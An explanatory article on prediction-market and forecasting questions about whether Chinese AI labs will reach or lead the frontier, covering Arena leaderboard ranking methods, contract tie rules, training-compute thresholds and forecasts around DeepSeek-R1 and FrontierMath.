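# Prediction-market questions on whether Chinese labs will reach or lead the AI frontier

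## How the forecasting platforms and the Arena leaderboard work

Since 2023, traders and forecasters have put probabilities on whether and when a Chinese company will have the world's best AI model. Some use prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Others use forecasting platforms, websites that collect probability estimates from their members and combine them without trading. The questions cover Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which would mainly have to catch OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The "frontier" is the field's term for the most capable publicly released models at a given date.

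Because "best" is too vague to settle a bet, whoever writes a question has to choose a proxy that anyone can look up on the closing date. They also have to set out resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the question ends as Yes or No. Most of the real-money contracts use Arena, a public leaderboard (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena) that ranks models by users' votes. The criteria also have to define "Chinese". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by …* (2024) counts a developer as Chinese if it has its headquarters in mainland China, if it does most of its language-model work there, or if mainland owners hold at least half of it. A company could therefore move its head office to Singapore and still count if it met either of the other two conditions.

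### Prices, forecasts and who settles them

Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, both sell contracts that pay $1 if the buyer's side is right and nothing if it is wrong. If a Yes contract on a Chinese lab ranking first costs 30 cents, the buyer gains 70 cents if it happens and loses 30 cents if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average and has a reason to buy, while one who puts it at 20% has a reason to sell. Their orders move the price until buying and selling balance, which is why people read 30 cents as a probability of about 30%.

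A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. In a 2022 fee schedule, Kalshi used the term "implied probability" for the price divided by $1, and charged a trading fee of 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The fee on 100 contracts at 30 cents was $1.47, which raised the probability a buyer needed to break even from 30% to about 31.5%. In markets with few traders, the price can differ from the probability by much more.

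Manifold works in a similar way, except that traders stake a site currency called mana. Anyone can open a market there, and its creator normally decides how it resolves. Metaculus members enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the US policy research organisation RAND, and Good Judgment Open, run by a company that grew out of academic research on forecasting, also publish crowd forecasts based on their members' estimates. Staff apply the resolution criteria on Metaculus and both of these platforms.

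The two real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, settle disputes differently. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it with a bond of their own. A first challenge starts a new round of proposals. A second sends the matter to a vote among holders of UMA, the token of the blockchain protocol that Polymarket uses for settlement, and the whole process takes four to six days. Proposals may be more restricted than this, because an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin describes a newer UMA contract that can limit them to an approved list of people. Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market FAQs*, its markets team finalises each result once a named source has published the data, and if data are missing, Kalshi can set what it considers a fair split between the two sides.

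Polymarket and Kalshi can therefore resolve questions about the same event differently. The law firm Steptoe describes a dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. More than $47 million had traded in Kalshi's market on who would perform.

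Once a question has ended, the Brier score gives a simple measure of how far off a forecast was:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower scores are better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within a year. The crowd's forecast was 30% when the question closed with a Yes, for a score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecaster who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and one at 90% would have scored 0.01. Some platforms add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles all these figures. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

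### From votes to Arena scores

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which the site's founders describe their method, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. Of the conversations, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, which matters when using the votes to judge whether a Chinese model is the best in the world.

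The votes only compare pairs, and no pair of models meets often enough to settle a whole ranking. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives every model a single strength, ξ. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Arena's software estimates the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to Arena scores on the scale used for chess ratings. On this scale, two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In a table that Arena published in autumn 2026, a Google model led with 1526 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 20th with 1487. Although they were 19 places apart, the 39-point gap means that the Google model would win only about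 56 of every 100 decided votes between them, if the answers were alike in length and formatting.

Arena scores a model only if it has at least 1,000 votes and is publicly available, or will be within two weeks, according to the site's testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Companies may test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels beforehand, a practice that critics of the leaderboard object to.

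### Confidence intervals and Rank (UB)

Arena shows a 95% confidence interval beside each model's score. The interval narrows as the model receives more votes. The leading Google model had 4,273 votes and an interval of ±10 points, while another Google model, in second place, had 20,779 votes and an interval of ±5.

For years the rank that Arena displayed took this uncertainty into account. Contracts refer to it as Rank (UB), for "upper bound", and the calculation is short:

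Rank (UB) of a model = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

In other words, a model falls behind only those rivals that are ahead of it even on the least favourable reading of their scores. The autumn 2026 table makes a convenient example:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1st by score | 1526 | 1516 to 1536 | 1 |
| Google, 2nd by score | 1522 | 1517 to 1527 | 1 |
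| Meta, 3rd by score | 1511 | 1505 to 1517 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 4th by score | 1507 | 1501 to 1513 | 3 |

Meta's upper limit is 1517, and neither Google model has a lower limit above that, so all three share first place. Anthropic's upper limit of 1513 is below both Google lower limits, which puts it third.

Chiang and colleagues chose this rule so that, with high probability, no model gets a worse rank than its true rank, and they accepted that some would get a better one. New models benefit most, because they have few votes and therefore wide intervals. In the same table, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had about a tenth as many votes as Kimi K3 and scored 1485, two points less, yet its best possible rank was 9th, compared with 11th for the older model.

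Arena has also changed its method while contracts were open. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new weighting of votes in July 2025 that widened the intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats, and corrected for two biases in them, including one towards the answer on the left. The largest change for traders was a new ranking method, which LMArena (2026) dates to 14 November 2025. Since then, every model has had a unique rank by score, with a "rank spread" beside it showing its best and worst possible positions. The Rank (UB) column has been removed, but the old rank can still be worked out because the best possible position uses the same formula. A weekly contract that Robinhood's *Best AI this week* page listed for 10 August 2026 still used the old column name.

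### Style control

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and a model can gain points that way without being more accurate. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it added four quantities to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The difference in length, for instance, starts out as

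(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 520 words against 500 hardly matter, while 40 against 20 matter a lot. The calculation then estimates how much each feature sways voters and credits that part of a win to style, leaving the rest to the model's strength. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. With the correction on, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

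LMSYS acknowledged that correcting for length may discount some real quality as well as padding, because a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Style control is now on by default, but most of the contracts use rankings without it. Robinhood, for example, tells traders on its page for a March 2026 contract to tick "Remove Style Control" before they check the result. The setting can affect how Chinese models rank. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of Arena's data, shows a DeepSeek model tied for third without style control and sixth with it on 25 June 2025. In autumn 2026, a Xiaomi model was 11th in Arena's table without style control, while no Chinese model ranked higher than 20th in the table with style control some weeks later. Turning style control off would have helped a trader betting on a Chinese lab in both snapshots, but two snapshots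 don't establish a pattern.

### How contracts treat a tie

If several contracts on Google had closed on the autumn 2026 table, with two Google models and one Meta model sharing first place under Rank (UB), the outcome would have depended on each contract's tie rule. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* rules, Google would not have won, because a tie does not count as a win. Read literally, those rules would have prevented a Google win even without Meta, because Google's own two models were tied. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules break ties by Arena score, then by votes, then by earlier release, so the Google model with 1526 points would have won. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a Kalshi contract sold through the brokerage app, had a harsher rule under which every option resolved to No in a tie, so everyone who had bet on a company lost.

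Polymarket's 2025 contract avoided the problem by using the highest Arena score instead of rank. A shared top score was enough for Yes, according to the rules copied in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) used Rank (UB) and broke ties between companies by score, then by votes. That question was still open when Arena dropped the Rank (UB) column, but its author had promised further instructions if the source changed its presentation.

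### Four things a question can ask

Ranking first is the most demanding test, and the dates on which the leaderboard is checked matter as much as how ties are treated. Under its TOPAI rules, Kalshi checks the leaderboard every morning until the deadline, so a lab needs only one day alone at the top. Under its TOPMODEL rules, Kalshi checks on a single morning. A lab that led for a week in March and lost the lead in April would win under the TOPAI rules but lose under a TOPMODEL contract dated 31 December.

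Ranking near the top is easier than ranking first, and it can be much easier under Rank (UB) because models can share a rank. In Cherry AI's June 2025 copy of the leaderboard, at least six models ranked third or higher because four or more shared third place. All of them would qualify as "top three" in a question that used that column.

A question about matching a named US result, such as GPT-4's score on some test, has a fixed target. A Chinese lab will probably reach it eventually, so the useful part of the forecast is the date, which gives an estimate of the lag between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. US labs may be well ahead again by the time a Chinese lab matches the result.

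Questions about whether a developer will train a model of a certain size test the developer's resources. The question writer sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model, and any developer that passes it counts, even if the model is mediocre. No public leaderboard shows training compute, so forecasters have to rely on what the company discloses or on outsiders' estimates.

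## 2023 to 2024: questions that defined the frontier by training compute

Metaculus members began forecasting the rise of Chinese AI labs in spring 2023. Arena had just started collecting votes, so the question writers used training compute instead to identify which labs were at the frontier.

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

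Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

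OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run. Most of the thresholds in the early questions make sense only when compared with that estimate.

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability in 2023. Labs had been getting better models by training larger ones on more data, and there was no agreed test of which model was best. The EU's AI Act also uses training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models for extra scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still calls compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

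### Frontier labs in China and elsewhere

On 2 May 2023, the forecaster Peter Wildeford (2023) posed the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, which covered undemocratic countries in general rather than China specifically. The 43 forecasters put the chance at 85%, and the question resolved Yes on 6 September 2023. Falcon 180B came out that same day, so the likely trigger was a lab in the United Arab Emirates, and the result shouldn't be taken as evidence that a Chinese lab had reached the frontier.

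The definition of a frontier lab in this family of questions can be inferred from Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of another Metaculus question. It lists four frontier labs as of 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face were among those that would qualify if their training compute grew about tenfold. Meta's LLaMA 65B had taken about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, and ten times that is roughly a quarter of GPT-4's compute. The threshold for a frontier lab was therefore probably around a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which Falcon 180B exceeded.

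Four weeks after Wildeford's question, two other Metaculus members, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked about China by name in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The final forecast was 83%, from 136 people. The question resolved Yes on 28 May 2024, 19 months before its deadline.

Metaculus' companion question, *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), used an explicit threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, "~10% of GPT-4". Only 14 people answered, and their median forecast was 3 July 2024. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 29 February to 5 November. Metaculus opened the question on the same day as the one about a Chinese frontier lab and resolved it to 28 May 2024, the day the other question resolved, so a single model probably settled both.

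The median was only 36 days later than 28 May, but a Chinese lab had probably passed the threshold before then. Zhipu, a Beijing company, released GLM-4 on 16 January 2024, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. The median was 169 days later than GLM-4's release, which fell outside the middle half of the forecast.

DeepSeek-V2, which came out three weeks before the resolution, shows how uncertain these judgements can be, because the answer for it would have depended on how the person resolving the question estimated its training compute. The actual figure was about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. When Epoch AI tested a method that infers compute from benchmark scores, it got 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model, more than twice the threshold.

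### A frontier model within five weeks

Metaculus opened another question on 11 January 2024, about a model instead of a lab. It belonged to a tournament that supported research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, according to Metaculus' *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* credits Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, with developing the tournament's questions.

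In Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), 37 forecasters gave an 81% chance of Yes. The deadline was almost three years away, but the question resolved Yes after 35 days. If the forecasters had thought the event equally likely on any day, their 81% would have implied only about a 5% chance of it happening that soon. Either Chinese labs were closer to the bar than the forecasters realised, or the bar was lower than they expected from the word "frontier".

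GLM-4 is the obvious candidate here too, since Zhipu released it five days after the question opened. That would make the Metaculus resolutions hard to reconcile. If GLM-4 was large enough to count as a frontier model in February, it had surely passed a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and the date question should have resolved to January instead of late May.

Two conditional questions opened alongside this one. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether a Chinese firm would train such a model on US cloud computers before 2025. Forecasters gave it 15%, and it resolved No. The other question is about a Chinese frontier model being trained mainly on Chinese chips. It closes on 31 December 2026, and 27 forecasters on Metaculus gave it 71%. In 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a model it had trained on its own Ascend chips with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is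 half of GPT-4's compute but about a fortieth of what the US company xAI used for Grok-3, so whether Pangu Ultra counts as a frontier model depends on which year's models it is compared with.

### How the threshold aged

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a fixed threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run is a fiftieth of the largest run after one year and a 250th after two. The table compares the 2.1 × 10²⁴ threshold with Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known run at each date.

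| Date | Largest known run | FLOP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, question opens | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| May 2024, question resolves | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 24 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 219 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 238 |

On the day the question resolved, a Chinese lab could meet the threshold with about 4% of the compute used for Google's largest known training run. The estimate of Gemini's compute is rough. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based estimates, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put Google's compute anywhere from 11 to 52 times the threshold. Even at 11 times, the threshold was slightly lower relative to the frontier than it had been a year earlier.

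Question writers could have avoided this by tying the threshold to the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The number of models above a fixed threshold, by contrast, grows over time. OpenAI reached 10²⁵ FLOP with GPT-4 in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level.

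A moving bar would have changed the result for China, which would have had a frontier model in 2024 but not by early 2025, even though Chinese labs were training larger models than before. In May 2024 the bar would have stood at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GLM-4 would still have passed comfortably. After Grok-3 it would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, was below that at an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵.

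### The lag to 10²⁶ FLOP

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long China would take to follow, so its forecasts are more informative than a Yes or No. The threshold is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The median forecast from 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, with quartiles of 6.6 and 16.1 months. They gave less than a 1% chance that a Chinese lab would reach the threshold more than a year before any Western one. Forecasting closed on 2 January 2025. The question had not resolved by September 2025 and is scheduled to resolve in 2030.

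The period measured by the question probably began in February 2025 with Grok-3, the earliest model on Epoch AI's list with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The median forecast implied that a Chinese lab would follow in early February 2026.

The trend in compute already suggested a longer wait. Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, against 4.8 times a year for models from elsewhere. China would need about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had reached when the data ended. A different fit to the same data gave a year and a half, still well above the forecasters' median.

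Forecasters seem to have been slow to notice how large the leading training runs had become. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) compares the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. The median from 23 forecasters was 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Weeks after the question opened in January 2025, the gap between Grok-3 and the largest Chinese model was more than ten times that amount. The forecast could still be right if China nearly catches up by 2030, but the median was 2.8 × 10²⁵ in September 2025, which suggests that few forecasters had revised their answers.

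### Manifold's markets on Chinese training runs

Manifold traders bet on round-number thresholds under stricter rules. *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* resolves Yes only if there is a credible report, from a news outlet, a government or an academic paper, that the run took place in China, with a valid calculation of its FLOP. A later retraction changes the result to No, and the market resolves as ambiguous if credible sources conflict and reach no consensus.

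| Threshold | Deadline | Price of Yes | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2024 | 77% | June 2025 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2026 | 82% | April 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2025 | 57% | February 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2026 | 73% | 9 May 2026 |

The first market was still unresolved five months after its deadline. One trader had rightly asked whether GLM-4 counted. Epoch AI estimates that both GLM-4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro had passed 10²⁵ FLOP before the deadline, which should have made Yes nearly certain in both 10²⁵ markets. But a database estimate doesn't necessarily establish where a model was trained, and Epoch AI may not have published it in time. Manifold's version with the later deadline was 18 points short of certainty. Some of that gap presumably reflects the burden of proof, and the rest could be chance, since the market had only five traders.

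Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, which closes at the end of 2026, had 13 traders in May, and some of the most detailed arguments came from bots. One bot bought No when the market's probability was 86%, giving its own estimate as 68%. It argued that the threshold was 33 times the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, and that Chinese companies increasingly trained on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run wouldn't count. It added that a Chinese lab might never disclose enough for a journalist to calculate the total.

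Another bot bought Yes at 75%, reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 were already at 15% to 30% of the threshold and that frontier compute grows fivefold a year. But the bot's own figure for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was only about 3% of the threshold. Its figure for Qwen, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches an estimate that Epoch AI's benchmark method had produced in a test, which was about twice the true value.

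Both bots overlooked Doubao-pro, which was trained with an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured for China, training compute quadruples in about 16 months, so a large enough run before the end of 2026 was quite plausible. The first bot's points about location and disclosure were therefore better reasons to bet on No than its point about size.

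A report of such a run in 2025 would have settled this market as Yes, so the May price of 73% suggests that traders knew of none almost 15 months after Grok-3's release. By then the lag had already passed the forecasters' median, unless a Chinese company had crossed the threshold abroad or without telling anyone. Either would satisfy the wording of the Metaculus question.

### What a Yes said about parity

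The Yes resolution in May 2024 meant that a Chinese lab could train a model with at least a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which was released 14 months earlier. This is useful to know about a country under US export controls on advanced chips, but a tenth is far from parity. The resolution also understated what Chinese labs could do, because it showed only that a model had passed the threshold, and GLM-4 had used more than half of GPT-4's compute.

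The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are hard to game. A company can tune a model to please Arena's voters, but it can only raise a run's compute by paying for more. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. No lab would spend that much to win a forecasting question. Compute is also easy to check if the developer publishes the parameter and training token counts, and it has grown steadily, so forecasters can extrapolate from the trend.

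Many leading developers stopped publishing their models' training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might have helped, because it required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) depended on the government confirming a run of that size, and 32 forecasters gave it a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order.

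The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) handles secrecy better than the earlier questions did. Its threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, with separate answers for US and non-US developers. It resolves on the developer's own statement or, failing that, on Epoch AI's estimate, even one that Epoch AI labels speculative. The threshold was twice the estimate for Grok 4 when the question opened, so an error as large as Epoch AI found in its benchmark-based estimates could decide the answer. Those estimates also undermine the reason for using compute, because if Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores, the question indirectly measures capability.

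The more basic objection is that labs differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in 2026 that the company had lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). A lab can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests may reduce the compute needed several-fold. By contrast, the same article judges that Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably Doubao-pro were inefficient for their size.

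Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, though Epoch's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. R1 used less than 1% of the compute of Grok-3, which was released a month later, so a rule that required at least a tenth of the largest training run's compute would have excluded R1 from the frontier.

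## October 2024 to March 2025: forecasts around the DeepSeek-R1 release

Despite its modest training compute, R1 reached Arena's top three within three days of its release on 20 January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), the release upset everyone's plans for Chinese New Year. By then, several platforms had questions open about how well Chinese models of any size would perform.

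### The top-three question

On 7 October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether a model from a Chinese organisation would rank in the top three on Arena's overall leaderboard in the next 12 months. The question drew 88 forecasters, compared with an average of 61 for the platform's older questions, and received 231 forecasts. The crowd's probability was 30% when the question closed on 23 January 2025. It resolved Yes because DeepSeek-R1 ranked third that day.

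The question used headquarters, place of work and ownership to test whether a developer was Chinese. Models from foreign companies with operations in China counted only if the Chinese subsidiary had done most of the development. These detailed rules weren't needed for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou and was a clear case. The question gave Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples of Chinese developers and didn't mention DeepSeek.

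"In the next 12 months" meant 12 months from the date of each forecast. A forecast made on 31 October 2024 covered the year to 31 October 2025, and it expired after 30 days unless the forecaster renewed it. Two snapshots in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) show part of the crowd's path:

| Date | Crowd forecast of Yes |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 27% to 28% |
| 22 and 23 November 2024 | 24% |
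| 23 January 2025, at closing | 30% |

The question's window moved forward every day, so the fall in November was not the decline expected when a fixed deadline approaches and nothing happens. Forecasters may have become slightly less confident in Chinese labs, or the more confident ones may have let their forecasts expire. Individual views varied widely. On 31 October, one person forecast 25% and another 4%.

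DeepSeek had shown an early version of R1, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November, but the crowd forecast was still 24% two and three days later. Even the final forecast of 30% may not reflect what people thought after seeing the full R1, because forecasts up to 30 days old still counted and the model had been out for only three days.

Arena's ranks at the time allowed ties, so R1 could rank third without having the third-highest score. *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI's o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, a post on the technology blog AI Code to Success, reports that R1 scored 1357 and that, with style control on, it tied with OpenAI's o1 for first place. A question that used style control would therefore also have resolved Yes, with R1 two places above the rank required. In the snapshots from June 2025 and autumn 2026, by contrast, Chinese models did better with style control off.

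### Matching o3 within six weeks

OpenAI had already published scores on 20 December 2024 for o3, a stronger successor to o1 that also reasons at length before it answers. Traders on Manifold's *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance* bet on whether a major Chinese developer would match any one of six of those scores by February 2025. A copy of the page from 8 January shows 15 traders and a price of 20%.

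The rules let developers use as much computing power as they liked on each answer and report their own scores. The market's creator would accept a reported score even if people suspected that the test questions had leaked into the training data, and would reject one only if the company seemed likely to commit outright fraud.

One trader made a reasonable case for Yes. DeepSeek had shown with R1-Lite-Preview that it could train a model to reason, and it was about to release a much better base model that it could train the same way. The trader thought matching o3 was plausible but that the end of January would be "a real time crunch". DeepSeek had also responded quickly to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, releasing R1-Lite-Preview only ten weeks later.

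When DeepSeek published its R1 paper, a comment on the market compared the scores:

| Test | What it covers | o3 (target) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2727 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | A US school mathematics contest | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard, unpublished mathematics problems | 25.2% | None reported |
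| ARC-AGI | Visual puzzles | 87.5% | None reported |

R1 was well behind o3 on all four tests it had taken. Codeforces ratings use the same kind of scale as Arena scores, so a deficit of 698 points means odds of more than 50 to one against R1 in a contest with o3. The table has no R1 scores for FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. Their organisers keep the relevant problems private, so a Chinese company could not simply run those tests and announce a score. In practice, traders were betting on the other four results.

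By 31 January the market's probability had fallen to 2%, with 21 traders, according to Manifold. No Chinese developer had announced a qualifying result, and the market almost certainly resolved No.

The 20% price looks too high in hindsight. Epoch AI has since measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The o3 market allowed about six weeks. Matching one score out of six is easier than matching a model's overall level, but OpenAI announced o3's results months before it released the model, so those six weeks began earlier than the point from which Epoch AI would have measured the lag.

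### Who would run FrontierMath?

A second Manifold market, *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*, could resolve Yes only if a Chinese model scored above 25.2% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. A Chinese company, university or government body had to report the score, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had to verify it. The market would resolve No if a Chinese model passed the mark in 2025 but this became widely known only afterwards.

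In mid-January 2025, one trader bought 650 mana of No and asked why anyone assumed that Epoch AI would share its test problems with Chinese companies. The trader argued that relations between the US and China were likely to get worse and that Epoch AI might fear a leak. Another trader, who had an order in to buy Yes at 46%, agreed that this was the most plausible way for the question to resolve No, but thought a Chinese model would very likely be good enough before 2026. Someone asked two people at Epoch AI whether they had a policy on which models to test, and suggested testing the best open model every quarter.

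One trader saw cost as another obstacle, estimating that OpenAI's run of o3 could have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which Epoch AI might not want to spend on somebody else's model. Another user replied that later models would need far less computing power for the same result, and that Epoch AI would have no reason to refuse to run a model whose weights anyone could download.

The price therefore combined two probabilities:

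P(Yes) = P(a Chinese model is good enough) × P(Epoch AI verifies it in time, given that it is)

Someone who gave 80% to the first and 60% to the second would have priced Yes at 48%. Someone with a much lower opinion of Chinese labs, who gave 50% and 96%, would have reached the same price, so readers can't tell from the market price alone which view it reflects.

Traders disagreed about capability too. One believed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and that OpenAI might have used 20,000 chips for a month or more on o3, which would make it hard for DeepSeek to use ten or a hundred times as much compute within the year. The trader's opponent thought that o3 had needed little more compute than o1, and gave a 75% chance that DeepSeek would improve its training methods by the equivalent of at least a threefold increase in compute.

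When a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, testers can run the model on another company's servers to avoid leaking their problems to the lab. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how the organisation did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, using the hosting company Fireworks. The same approach would not work for a Chinese model that only its developer can run.

*How far behind are open models* warns that outside hosts may degrade a model's performance and so exaggerate the gap between open Chinese models and closed US ones. Epoch AI checked for this and found that V3.2 did equally well on public benchmarks through Fireworks and through DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full 290. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error is about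 4.3 percentage points with 100 problems and 2.5 with 290. If a Chinese model had scored near 25.2%, the choice of sample could have determined how the market resolved.

The target was also less reliable than it appeared. OpenAI had produced o3's 25.2% itself, on an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI took no part in the run. Epoch AI says its own results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power per answer, or different problems. OpenAI also had access to the benchmark that no Chinese lab had. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but it makes 25.2% a questionable target for a competitor that had never seen the test.

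Epoch AI's results for Google's models suggest that the threshold was hard to reach under Epoch AI's own test conditions. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%. It lost another 7% of the problems to technical errors, but would have fallen short even if it had solved all of them. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 38%. Between the two tests, Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model could use on each problem tenfold, which may explain some of the rise.

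The market's creator had promised to use their own judgement if the benchmark changed, and to resolve at the current price if no fair comparison was possible. According to Manifold, the price was 23% on 12 July 2025, with 85 traders, and 15% on 14 December, with 108. Late in the year, a commenter brought up DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised mathematics model. One trader bought 750 mana of No, expecting that Epoch AI wouldn't test the model and that it would do badly if tested. With 17 days left and no verified score, the market was likely to resolve No.

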